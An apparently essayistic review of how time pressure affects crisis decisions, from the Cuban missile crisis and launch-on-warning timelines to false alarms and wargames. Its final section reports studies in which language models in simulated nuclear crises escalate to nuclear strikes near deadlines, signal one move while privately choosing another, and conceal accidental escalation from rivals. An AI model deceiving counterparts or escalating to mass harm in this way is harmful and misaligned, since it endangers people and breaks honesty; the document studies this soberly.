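A deadline can make these tendencies worse. Officials choosing between painful options may ease their distress by exaggerating the merits of one and the faults of the rest. George thought this was especially likely to distort a decision when a leader rushes to get it over with and gives up time he could have used to seek advice. He also cited Janis's description of "hypervigilance", a near-panic state in which a person switches between alternatives and then seizes on whatever seems to promise immediate relief.

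Time also lets people recover from a bad first reaction. When President Truman learned that China had intervened in the Korean War, he impulsively blamed his Republican opponents before settling down to deal with the crisis. George thought such outbursts could be useful because they give a person a moment to regroup. A sudden crisis that needs an immediate answer may not allow that moment.

Government departments may behave differently from the individuals in them. George reports that departments under stress often search for information more widely and intensively, and that some of the usual bureaucratic obstacles weaken. When time is very short, however, departments are likely to apply their contingency plans unchanged, even when the situation differs from the one they planned for.

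Searching for fewer alternatives isn't always a mistake. Klein (2008) describes research on people such as naval commanders, nuclear plant operators and nurses, who mostly did not compare options. They recognised the kind of situation they were in, which suggested what to do. A researcher who judged decision quality by counting alternatives would give them a poor score. But this way of deciding depends on having seen many similar cases, and no president has had much practice at nuclear confrontations.

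In some well-known cases, leaders could not cope. Stalin seems to have become depressed for a time after Germany invaded in 1941, and Anthony Eden nearly collapsed after the failure at Suez in 1956. A high official told George in 1984 that two important members of President Kennedy's advisory group had become passive and unable to do their jobs during the Cuban missile crisis. These cases are evidence about stress more than about deadlines. Eden broke down after his decision had failed, and by then he was under little time pressure. In Kennedy's group, others noticed the two men's condition and took over their duties.

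Detailed studies of several other crises, including the Berlin blockade and the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973, found that decision quality often improved or at least stayed acceptable. George thought highly of this work but pointed out that the researchers could not measure how much stress each official felt. The studies may have covered mostly officials on the rising side of the curve.

### Kennedy's first week

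The Cuban missile crisis is the best-documented case of a government that thought it had time and chose to use it. When Kennedy first met his advisers on Tuesday 16 October 1962, they had no plan. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later wrote that nobody in September had thought about what to do if the Soviets ignored Kennedy's warnings, and that Kennedy had to begin "almost from a standing start" (quoted in The New York Review of Books). Intelligence specialists estimated that the missiles would be ready to fire in about ten days.

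According to George's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, one of Kennedy's first decisions was not to let anyone hurry him. Almost everyone initially favoured an air strike on the missile sites, and Kennedy did too on Tuesday and Wednesday. On Tuesday the only options briefly seemed to be a strike or accepting the missiles, and he pressed his advisers to think of something else. Someone had briefly mentioned a blockade that day, and on Wednesday Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, developed it into a serious option. Support for the strike gradually declined. Kennedy settled on the blockade on Saturday 20 October and announced it on Monday.

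If Kennedy had had to decide on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, he would probably have ordered the strike. He said later that if they had acted in the first twenty-four hours, "I don't think we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did." He had good reason to praise his own patience after a success, but the change in his advisers' preferences over the week supports his account.

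McNamara's view of the danger also changed as he had more time to think. He first argued that "a missile is a missile" and that the United States might accept the ones in Cuba, but shortly afterwards he took the threat more seriously and was less willing to leave the missiles in place.

During the week, the advisers also learned things that counted against a strike. Politicians had hoped for a "surgical" attack that would destroy every missile, but they soon heard that the armed forces could not guarantee one, according to *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (Glaeser, 2025). They never learned some of the most important facts. The CIA thought there were a couple of thousand Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were about 40,000, and some of their short-range nuclear weapons were already operational. A president who attacked on the first day would have started a much bigger fight than he expected.

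The ten-day estimate was partly wrong. Glaeser writes that the first missiles were combat ready by 14 October, two days before Kennedy's first meeting, and that the Soviets could have fitted the warheads, which were stored nearby, within days. If the deadline for a decision was when the missiles were ready to fire, time had nearly run out for some of them before the Americans began to deliberate. The Americans deliberated for a week because they believed they had time. With more accurate intelligence, they might have felt much more rushed and made a worse decision.

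They also spent their time unevenly. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews an analysis by Clark McCauley that divides the episode into two decisions. The group quickly agreed that the United States needed a tough military response, then considered carefully which kind. McCauley thought the quick decision was a case of groupthink, Janis's term for when members of a group value agreement so much that they stop thinking critically. The same people made both decisions in the same week, so a shortage of time cannot explain why they gave the first so little thought.

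A blockade could stop more missiles from arriving but could not remove those already in Cuba. George notes that after seven days of planning, the government still went public without having worked out how the blockade would lead to their removal. In the week of 22 October the Americans also created a second deadline of their own by moving enough troops and equipment to start bombing a week later and invade a week after that. Glaeser thinks these preparations determined how long there was to reach a peaceful settlement, and that Kennedy would more likely than not have called for an invasion if Khrushchev had refused to back down. George is less sure, because Kennedy was moving towards an air strike but had not committed to one when the crisis ended.

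The case is good evidence that a few days can change a government's choice. It is harder to tell how much the time helped and how much Kennedy helped by asking for more options and keeping his own opinion from influencing his advisers. If he had announced on Tuesday morning that he wanted an air strike, he might have spent the rest of the week planning one.

### Nineteen crises and a disputed score

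Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined whether the quality of presidents' decision-making was linked to the outcomes of 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973. They scored each crisis for seven symptoms of defective decision-making, including failing to survey the alternatives or objectives fully, failing to examine the risks of the preferred choice, searching poorly for information and handling it in a biased way. Outside experts rated each outcome by its effect on American interests and on the level of international conflict. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for the United States and to increase international conflict.

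This is probably the most direct evidence that the quality of the process matters. It is not evidence about haste, because none of the seven symptoms is a shortage of time. A president's search can be good or bad whether it lasts three days or three months.

The correlation could also arise without bad procedures causing bad outcomes. A crisis that offers no good options may produce both a confused discussion and a poor result. A very short deadline could do the same, by ruling out the best responses however well the government works. People who write about a fiasco also have more reason to look for what went wrong in the meetings than people who write about a success. Scoring the process from their accounts can therefore build some of the correlation into the data, even if separate raters score the outcomes.

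Welch's *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989) challenged the study on its best-documented case, the missile crisis, which Janis had long presented as a model of good decision-making. Welch argued that the study's sources looked incomplete in light of new evidence, and he also criticized its conclusions and criteria. Historians were then first seeing records such as the transcripts that Welch and Blight introduced in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Herek, Janis and Huth replied in the same issue of the journal with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

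How much could one wrongly scored crisis matter? A correlation is the average, over all the cases, of

*(standard score for process) × (standard score for outcome)*

where a standard score is a case's distance from the average in standard deviations. If the missile crisis were two standard deviations better than average on both, it would contribute 2 × 2 ÷ 19, or about 0.21, to the correlation. Rescoring its process as average would remove roughly that much. This would weaken a strong relationship but not abolish it. The more serious implication is for the other eighteen crises. If the sources were misleading about the crisis that scholars had studied most, they may be misleading about the rest, and nobody can tell in which direction.

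Good procedures do not guarantee a good result. Esser reports that Philip Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten famous decisions in 1992, including three they had added to Janis's own cases. Two of those three, the rescue of the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980, did not fit the groupthink pattern but still had disappointing results.

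### Haste and outcomes

In *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), Schafer and Crichlow returned to the same nineteen crises to find out what makes the process go wrong. They identified five conditions that led to errors in handling information, including the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership, the lack of methodical procedures, and a group's exaggerated opinion of itself. Stress and short deadlines were not among the five. Tetlock's group likewise found no support for Janis's idea that a threatening, provocative situation helps to cause groupthink.

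Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, tested time constraints directly. They coded 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993 for stress and shortage of time, group structure, and how well the group handled information. Twenty-one foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. Group structure and information handling were both significantly related to outcomes. Stress and time constraints mattered very little for outcomes or for information handling.

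This result is a real problem for the view that haste ruins decisions, but 31 cases are too few to refute it. If time pressure had a correlation of 0.5 with poor handling of information, a simple test on 31 cases would detect it about five times in six. If the correlation were 0.3, the test would detect it only about three times in eight. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

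An effect on outcomes would be harder still to find. Suppose time pressure affects outcomes only by spoiling the handling of information, with a correlation of 0.3 for the first step and 0.5 for the second. The correlation between time pressure and outcomes is then

*0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15*

A study of 31 decisions would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting this effect. Raising that chance to four in five would require around 350 well-documented decisions. Schafer and Crichlow's later book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, covered 39.

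Bad procedures can cause time pressure as well as result from it. Esser describes how Hensley and Griffin, who studied a university dispute, proposed counting failure to extend the time for a decision as a symptom of a bad process. Some leaders are short of time because nobody asked whether the deadline could move. Kennedy did ask, in effect, on the first day. A statistical study that treats time pressure as part of the situation cannot distinguish leaders who had only two days to decide from those who imposed that limit on themselves.

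Researchers have shown that hurried people consider fewer alternatives and make more mistakes on tasks with correct answers, with some exceptions in groups. They have also found that governments that search badly tend to get worse results, though this finding depends on disputed scoring. Nobody has shown that governments in a hurry get worse results than governments with time. It is reasonable to expect some effect, and the missile crisis shows how it could happen, but the historical studies suggest that over a period of days, time pressure matters less than how a leader runs the group.

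## Missile warning and decisions made in minutes

President Kennedy took most of a week to settle on a blockade, but a president who learns that missiles are flying towards the United States would have only minutes. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) quotes the memoirs of Ronald Reagan, who was appalled at having "six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

The time pressure comes from launch on warning, which means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. American land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, so a president who waits until the attack lands may lose most of them.

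### The time budget

Missiles from Russia take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast take about half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground radars, which can confirm that the missiles are real, detect missiles from distant silos about ten minutes after launch, according to Knight-Boyle.

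Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, supplies the figures for the later steps. In Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the president may have six minutes or less to decide. The Pentagon then checks his identity and sends the order, and all the land-based missiles could be gone within five minutes. In minutes, the budget looks like this:

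| Step | Attack from Russia | Attack from a nearby submarine | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 30 | 15 | Congressional Research Service |
| Sending the order and launching | −5 | −5 | Blair |
| Waiting for the radars | −10 | – | Knight-Boyle |
| Briefing | −0.5 | −0.5 | Blair |
| President's decision | −6 | −6 | Blair |
| Left for assessing the warning and reaching the president and his advisers | 8.5 | 3.5 | Remainder |

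The submarine column has no separate wait for radar because a missile fired close to the coast may come within radar range soon after launch. Its 3.5 minutes therefore also include detection.

Any delay in the last row shortens the president's six minutes. If officers took 12 minutes to assess a Russian attack and gather the advisers, he would have 2.5 minutes left. Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives a similar estimate of two or three minutes at best. The Congressional Research Service cites other analysts who say only that he would have less than ten. In the submarine case, 9.5 minutes of assessment would leave him no time. He may also be asleep. Reuters' *Nuclear strategists call for bold move* (2017) opens with a scenario in which an officer wakes the president at 3 a.m. to report 100 missiles.

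### A deadline that depends on policy

This deadline applies to the land-based missiles in silos, not to all retaliation. Submarines at sea would survive the attack and, as Blair points out, can wait months for an order. In Hermann's terms, the arrival of the warheads transforms the decision about whether to use the land-based missiles, but leaves open whether to retaliate.

Blair thinks the military nevertheless pushes presidents towards the early deadline, a pressure he calls "jamming". He quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that official policy was to be able to absorb a first wave of attacks but that commanders never accepted this in practice. President Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning, but according to Blair, the military kept jamming whoever played the president in exercises.

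Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) made the opposite case in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress ordered. They interviewed 33 experts and tried out their ideas in two table-top exercises. They wanted to keep the ability to launch quickly, because an enemy who knows about it has less to gain from striking first, and because a president can always decline to use it. They also recommended earlier warning, better-prepared advisers and forces that are harder to destroy, to reduce the need to hurry. In their view, the most likely cause of a rushed nuclear decision was an enemy's limited use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, which would leave hours or days to decide.

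The two sides are partly talking about different moments. Chambers and colleagues focus mainly on what an enemy thinks before attacking, and Blair on what a president does after a warning that may be false. But the two are hard to separate, because the threat of a prompt launch deters only if the enemy believes a president would order one. The drills and checklists that make this believable also make it harder for the president to wait.

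### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, and at other command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack. Somebody had let a test scenario into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked the raw data from the satellites and radars, found no missiles, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

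Early on 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines and, seconds later, many more. Real missiles might have landed within 15 minutes. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing, displays at different command centres showed different attacks, and NORAD's sensors showed nothing. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced the false alarms to a failed 46-cent computer chip, which put 2s into messages where the missile count should have been 0.

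Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, described one such alarm in his memoirs. President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard in a phone call at night that about 250 missiles were coming, and in a second call that there were 2,200. He was about a minute from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that the other warning systems showed nothing. Historians have variously dated the incident to 1979 and 1980.

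Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, screens at a Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow showed one missile launch from the United States and then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the chances of a real attack were about even. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

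In all three cases a second source of information exposed or confirmed the error. American practice now requires a second source. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that warning assessments draw on two independent kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and radar. How long the check takes depends on where the fault is. In 1979 and 1980 the computers failed but the sensors were working, so officers could check with the sensor sites. In 1983 a sensor itself was wrong, and the Soviets had to wait until real missiles would have come into radar range. That wait is the ten-minute row of the budget. A president who feels rushed can skip it, and Knight-Boyle warns that he might order a launch before the radar data arrive.

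Petrov made his report before he had the radar result. As Hermann would have predicted, he relied on what he already believed about the other side. His belief was sensible, but it would have misled him if the enemy had opened with a few missiles aimed at Moscow's command centres.

Some errors come to light slowly. In 2018, an employee in Hawaii sent out a false missile alert. Knight-Boyle notes that the state agency took 38 minutes to send a correcting text message, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia. The public did not know what the armed forces knew at once, that they had detected nothing.

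It is tempting to conclude from these escapes that the system works. If each alarm had a probability *p* of ending in a launch, the chance of surviving three would be

*(1 − p)³*

If *p* is 10 percent, the chance of three survivals is 73 percent. Even if *p* is 50 percent, the chance is one in eight, which is lucky but not astonishing. The chance falls below the usual 5 percent standard only when *p* exceeds 63 percent. The three cases also provide little evidence about how presidents would decide. Blair writes that no president was notified in any of the Cold War's close calls in the United States, so the people who showed good judgement were warning officers and their commanders.

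None of the three happened during a confrontation like that of October 1962 either, although relations were very bad in September 1983. This matters because the right response to an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose the warning system produces a false alarm on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is perhaps one in 10 million, an alarm is 10,000 times likelier to be false than real. During a grave crisis, when the chance of an attack is one in 100, the same alarm is ten times likelier to be real than false. The numbers are invented, but an officer who used the quiet-night odds during a crisis, or the crisis odds on a quiet night, would probably misjudge the alarm.

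Presidents may also hear about more alarms now. Blair wrote in 2018 that a surge in missile tests and launches around the world had led officers to notify presidents of ambiguous threats several times in about a decade.

### A decision somebody has already planned

Missile warning has the high threat and short time of a crisis as Hermann defined it, and he named the detection of a missile attack as a case with even less time than Korea in 1950. But governments have expected such an attack for decades and planned for it in detail, which puts it in the reflexive corner of his cube. In such situations, he expected officials to carry out a ready plan even faster than they would decide in a crisis. He thought that merely knowing they had already considered the problem could lead them to respond almost automatically.

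American procedure fits the prediction closely. Blair (2007) describes it as "going to war by checklist". The president chooses from a book of prepared strikes, which officials simplified after Carter complained that it was too dense for a quick decision. One former military aide compared the simplified version to a breakfast menu. Planners at Strategic Command can devise a new strike during an emergency, but Knight-Boyle reports that they have time only for small ones. Hermann allowed for this kind of "minor alteration" of a plan.

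The fit is better for the planners than for the president, because they have rehearsed the attack for years and he may have had only one briefing. Kos and Gibbons (2025) found in *A Sobering Duty* that presidents came to office with very different amounts of nuclear experience. Carter had trained in reactor technology, while Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb. A president can therefore be surprised by an event that his government has anticipated, and his advisers may be following a routine while he is in a crisis. His surprise may matter little, since a high threat and a short deadline were enough to change how Hermann's players made decisions.

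Hermann returned to the subject in the late 1980s in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*. He still thought a crisis could improve decisions by bringing in the most qualified people and clearing away bureaucratic obstacles. He was more worried about a threatened nuclear attack, when there might be extremely little time to verify information and the enemy might be feeding in false reports. The improvements he described also take time to arrange. In exercises and real alerts that Blair describes, officials often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none joined the call, which left the president alone with the general who briefs him on the strike options.

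### Playing the president

The most detailed simulation of this decision is by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg. Players take the role of the president in virtual reality. An alarm sounds, an officer takes them to a secure room, and a clock counts down from 15 minutes while advisers report an incoming attack and press for a decision. Players are shown three retaliatory options, which would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*. The simulation stops when an aide shows them the launch codes.

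Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two controlled observations, collecting data from September to December 2021, and interviewed the players afterwards. The players were Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to *The Nuclear Biscuit*, from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a conversation with Weiner, Riles said that two thirds of the players launched nuclear weapons, many of them escalating the conflict, even when they had heard that the warning might be false. Weiner said that players fell back on familiar language about protecting the missiles instead of thinking about how many people would die. Kütt had earlier made a stronger claim in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, saying that most people chose an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". The researchers concluded that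 presidents may not decide as rationally as nuclear policy assumes.

The options people are given may contribute to this as much as time pressure does. In a separate survey experiment, Weiner gave some people only a choice of nuclear strikes and told others that they could also decline to launch. More people declined when they were told they could. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* reports that the additional people who declined would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. They apparently wanted to hold back but did not think to ask for an option that was not listed.

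Time pressure and a short list of options probably reinforce each other, since a person with an hour has more chance to notice a missing option. To find out how much each contributes, researchers would need to run the same scenario with short and long time limits, and with and without "do not launch" on the card. The reported two-thirds figure comes from players who all had only minutes, so we can't infer from it how many would have launched with a day to think.

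More than 30 senior House and Senate staff members also tried the exercise in January 2022, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. These sessions were demonstrations, so they provide little evidence of how officials differ from students. Presidents have seldom taken part in anything comparable. In a 1982 exercise called Ivy League, former Secretary of State William Rogers played the president while Reagan watched. Thomas Reed, an aide who was there, recalled Reagan's shock as the map of the United States filled with red dots marking nuclear explosions. Reagan's reaction shows that such an exercise can affect a president deeply, but it doesn't show what he would have done, because Rogers was giving the orders.

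### Whether AI adds minutes or removes them

When he led Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. The hope is that software will sort the sensor data, assemble a clear picture and prepare options faster than staff officers can. In the time budget above, officers have 8.5 minutes to assess an attack from Russia and bring people together. If AI cut this to 5.5, the president would have nine minutes instead of six. Chambers and colleagues had already argued in 2019 that better tools for presenting information could relieve time pressure, though they did not argue for AI in particular.

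The opposing argument is that AI will also make warnings harder to believe. In the 2026 essay *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente warn that AI-enabled deception can outpace verification. If officers needed four extra minutes to rule out a faked attack, they would use up the three minutes AI had saved, and the president would have one minute less to decide than without AI. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* describes both possible safety gains and a risk of escalation from AI decision support, and recommends experimental wargames because good data are hard to get.

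Speed can also tempt a government to set an earlier deadline. If an enemy can plan and strike faster, commanders may want the president's answer sooner, and the minutes saved in assessment will go to launching earlier. A government could go further and let computers launch without waiting for a person. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that a state might be tempted to do this because it might make a nuclear threat more believable. Congress, by contrast, declared in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear order.

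AI will probably save some minutes in handling data, but it cannot bring a distant missile into radar range any sooner, and waiting for radar is what settled the 1983 alarm. Whether a president gets the time saved depends on what commanders do with it. He would gain far more from a policy that didn't require firing the silo missiles before an attack lands, because he could then wait to see whether there had been an attack.

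## Language models playing nuclear crises with and without deadlines

Organisers of crisis games could seldom find enough people to replay the same crisis with different deadlines. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can replay a crisis as often as a researcher likes. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, 12 of which had a deadline. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

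Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back and lost all four of its games against the other two models. With a deadline, it escalated to nuclear threats or strikes in every game and won six of eight. Payne, of King's College London, concludes that a model that looks safe in one time frame may be dangerous in another. That may well be true, but his deadlines changed several things at once and probably didn't change how much time the model had to think.

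### A turn, step by step

The two imaginary states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has 1,944 nuclear warheads, better technology and a cautious young president. State Beta has 347 warheads, a much larger army and a leader who likes dramatic gestures.

At the start of each turn, a model reflects on the situation, on whether its rival's past signals matched the rival's actions, and on its own skill at forecasting. It then forecasts the rival's next action and says how confident it is. Finally, it writes a public signal of what it intends to do and privately chooses an action, which may be quite different from the signal. The 30 available actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scores them from −95 to 1,000 but shows the models only the descriptions.

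Both sides go through these steps without seeing the other's current signal or choice. The program then reveals the two actions, shifts territory towards the side that escalated further, and reduces both sides' forces. A side that gets five points ahead on territory wins at once. Any action at the nuclear level has a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident, which moves the action one to three steps further up the list than the model chose. The program reports the accident only to the side that had it. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its rival that it had escalated by mistake.

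As in the Inter-Nation Simulation, fixed formulas determine the consequences, and here they favour escalation. A side that shows restraint while its rival escalates loses ground. Winning is therefore a poor measure of decision quality, because a model could weigh its options carefully, forecast well and still lose by refusing to escalate as far as its opponent.

### What changed with a deadline

The nine open-ended games used three scenarios, one about keeping allies and two about a rising power challenging a declining one. The twelve deadline games used four others: a race for minerals (15 turns), an expected nuclear first strike (15 turns), a plot to overthrow the government (20 turns) and a standoff over territory (12 turns). If neither side had won by the last turn, the one with more territory was declared the winner.

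| | Open-ended games | Deadline games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2's wins against other models | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Claude's wins against other models | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Gemini's wins against other models | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| GPT-5.2's median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2's average action | 78 | 200 |
| Claude's average action | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini's average action | 183 | 180 |
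| Average length of game | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |

Only GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. Claude won less often with deadlines mainly because it lost all three of its games against GPT-5.2, having won all three without them. GPT-5.2's average action rose only to about the level of the other two models, so its restraint in the open-ended games needs explaining as much as its aggression under deadlines.

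The jump in peak escalation from 175 to 900 is real but somewhat inflated. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000, all-out nuclear war, twice, both times by accident, after choosing 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Using the levels it chose, the median would be about 790. The scale also ranks a threat to destroy cities (850) above a campaign of several nuclear strikes (725). Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war.

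Games with deadlines were bound to be shorter, since they had to stop after 12 to 20 turns and the others could run to 40. The more informative result is that half of them ended within two turns of the limit, including two that one side won with a nuclear strike on the last turn.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for these results. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have landed in deadline games about 3 percent of the time. The figure is the same for Claude's results, but this adds little evidence because half of Claude's games were against GPT-5.2. The sample is small, so a few more games could change the percentages a good deal.

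### The last turns of one game

In one game about the plot to overthrow the government, GPT-5.2 was losing territory to Gemini as the 20-turn limit approached. On turn 17 it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18 it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional offensive. After earlier gaps between GPT-5.2's signals and its actions, Gemini forecast another conventional offensive for turn 19.

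GPT-5.2 reasoned that turn 19 had to set up turn 20 and that it was behind on territory, the only thing that counted. It chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) and described them as strictly limited to military targets in the disputed area. The accident rule then raised the action by three steps, the maximum, which made it an attack on Gemini's capital and cities.

In both games GPT-5.2 chose actions that an accident could turn into all-out war, though it did not choose all-out war itself, and it was bad luck that this happened. At 950, one step below the top, any accident is enough, so the chance of all-out war is 5 to 15 percent. At 725, only a three-step jump is enough, so the chance is 1.7 to 5 percent if jumps of one, two and three steps are equally likely.

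### The end-of-game effect

GPT-5.2's reasoning was clearest in the race for minerals. On the fifteenth and last turn, it was behind Claude and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to using nuclear weapons was "certain strategic defeat". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. The deadline left it no more turns but did not reduce its time to think, since it went through the same reflection, forecast and decision steps as on the first turn.

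This fits the end-of-game effect, which may also have influenced the last period of Hermann's experiment. Researchers usually study it with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. In a typical version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if neither does, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more points in any single round, but in a repeated game the other player can retaliate in the next round, unless the current round is the last.

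People usually cooperate only 10 to 20 percent of the time in a known final round, according to Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. He found that Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of ten and never in round ten, while Anthropic's strongest models still cooperated in about 57 percent of final rounds. The drop can disappear when the number of rounds is hidden. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), cooperation stayed at around 90 percent to the end of games with a hidden limit of 15 rounds. The effect also depends on the model. A fairly small model in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) almost always contributed its usual amount, even in a known final round.

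The same logic can push a losing side towards a desperate move. Suppose that winning is worth 100, and that a nuclear strike has an even chance of winning but does damage worth 30. The strike is then worth

*0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20*

Waiting is worth 100*q*, where *q* is the chance of recovering on a later turn. With ten turns left, *q* might be 40 percent, which makes waiting worth 40, compared with 20 for striking. On the last turn *q* is zero, so striking is better. A player would reach the same conclusion about that last turn with a week to consider it as with a minute.

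The scenarios in the "open-ended" games set no deadline, but the models knew that play would stop after turn 40. Few games lasted that long. In one that did, Claude signalled on turn 40 that it would move nuclear weapons forward and then threatened to destroy its rival's cities instead. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect from the end-of-game effect.

### Stakes, wording and clocks

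The end-of-game effect cannot explain every deadline game, because half of them ended more than two turns before the limit. In the first-strike scenario, Gemini chose all-out war on turn 4 of 15, and GPT-5.2's other accidental all-out war came on turn 5. The scenario's wording is a more likely cause in those games. Both players read that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that the side that hesitates "faces total annihilation". In the scenario about the plot, they read that when the alternative is national annihilation, "all options must be considered". In the open-ended scenarios, the players risked losing allies and prestige but did not face destruction. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) quotes GPT-5.2 describing its acceptance of risk as "high but rational under existential stakes".

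Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. He still thinks the deadlines explain the difference, because GPT-5.2 behaved consistently across the scenarios with deadlines and across those without. He also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario in which nobody enforced the deadline and GPT-5.2 held back. Comparing the same scenario with and without an enforced deadline would be much better evidence, because the threat stays the same, but he gives no figures for those rounds. Even if the figures supported his view, they would show the effect of a final turn, not of having less time to think.

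Language models can handle a limit on turns much better than a limit on time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of models negotiate a job offer. With a limit of five to nine turns, two copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal about 99 percent of the time. The researchers then set a limit of four to six minutes instead, and counted each word as taking the time it would take to say aloud. The copies reached a deal only 4 percent of the time when told the deadline just once, at the start, and 32 percent when they saw the time remaining at each turn. Payne's games test only how well a model plans for its last turn, and a model that does this well may still be bad at noticing that its time is almost up.

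### Separating a last turn from a lack of time

To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could keep one scenario's text fixed and independently vary whether the players know when the game will end and how much they can think before each move. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had already ended prisoner's dilemma games at random, with a stated probability of 10, 25 or 75 percent after each round. A crisis game with a one-in-fifteen chance of stopping after each turn would last 15 turns on average, but the players would not know in advance which turn was the last. The researcher could limit thinking by capping the number of words a model may write before it chooses, or by using a clock like Sehgal's.

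| Ending | Thinking before each move | Prediction if the last turn matters | Prediction if time pressure matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 15 turns on average | Ample | Restraint | Restraint |
| Known, turn 15 | Ample | Escalation near turn 15 | Restraint |
| Random, 15 turns on average | Tight | Restraint | Escalation from the start |
| Known, turn 15 | Tight | Escalation near turn 15 | Escalation from the start |

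Running all four versions with and without the sentences about annihilation would also test the effect of the wording. If nuclear use rose from 50 percent of games in one version to 70 percent in another, a researcher would need about 93 games of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Running that many games is feasible with language models but not with senior officials.

A word limit would still reproduce only part of what a deadline does to people. Hermann's petty officers had less time to think, but some were probably also anxious, and a model with a word limit may not behave like an anxious person.

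### Newer tests and different prompts

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected to see the same rush to nuclear weapons when they gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers. But the players found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Players used nuclear weapons only in a third version, in which that side had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could make any move they liked instead of choosing from a list, so they don't know which difference from Payne's games mattered. Goals may also have contributed to Payne's result, since players in the race for minerals learned exactly what they had to control, and by when, to win everything.

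Models also look far more cautious when they answer a single question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 76 escalation scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of his games. Part of the gap is simple arithmetic, because a long game offers many chances to escalate. If each choice carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, a game of 20 turns with two players would see it at least once with probability

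*1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55 percent*

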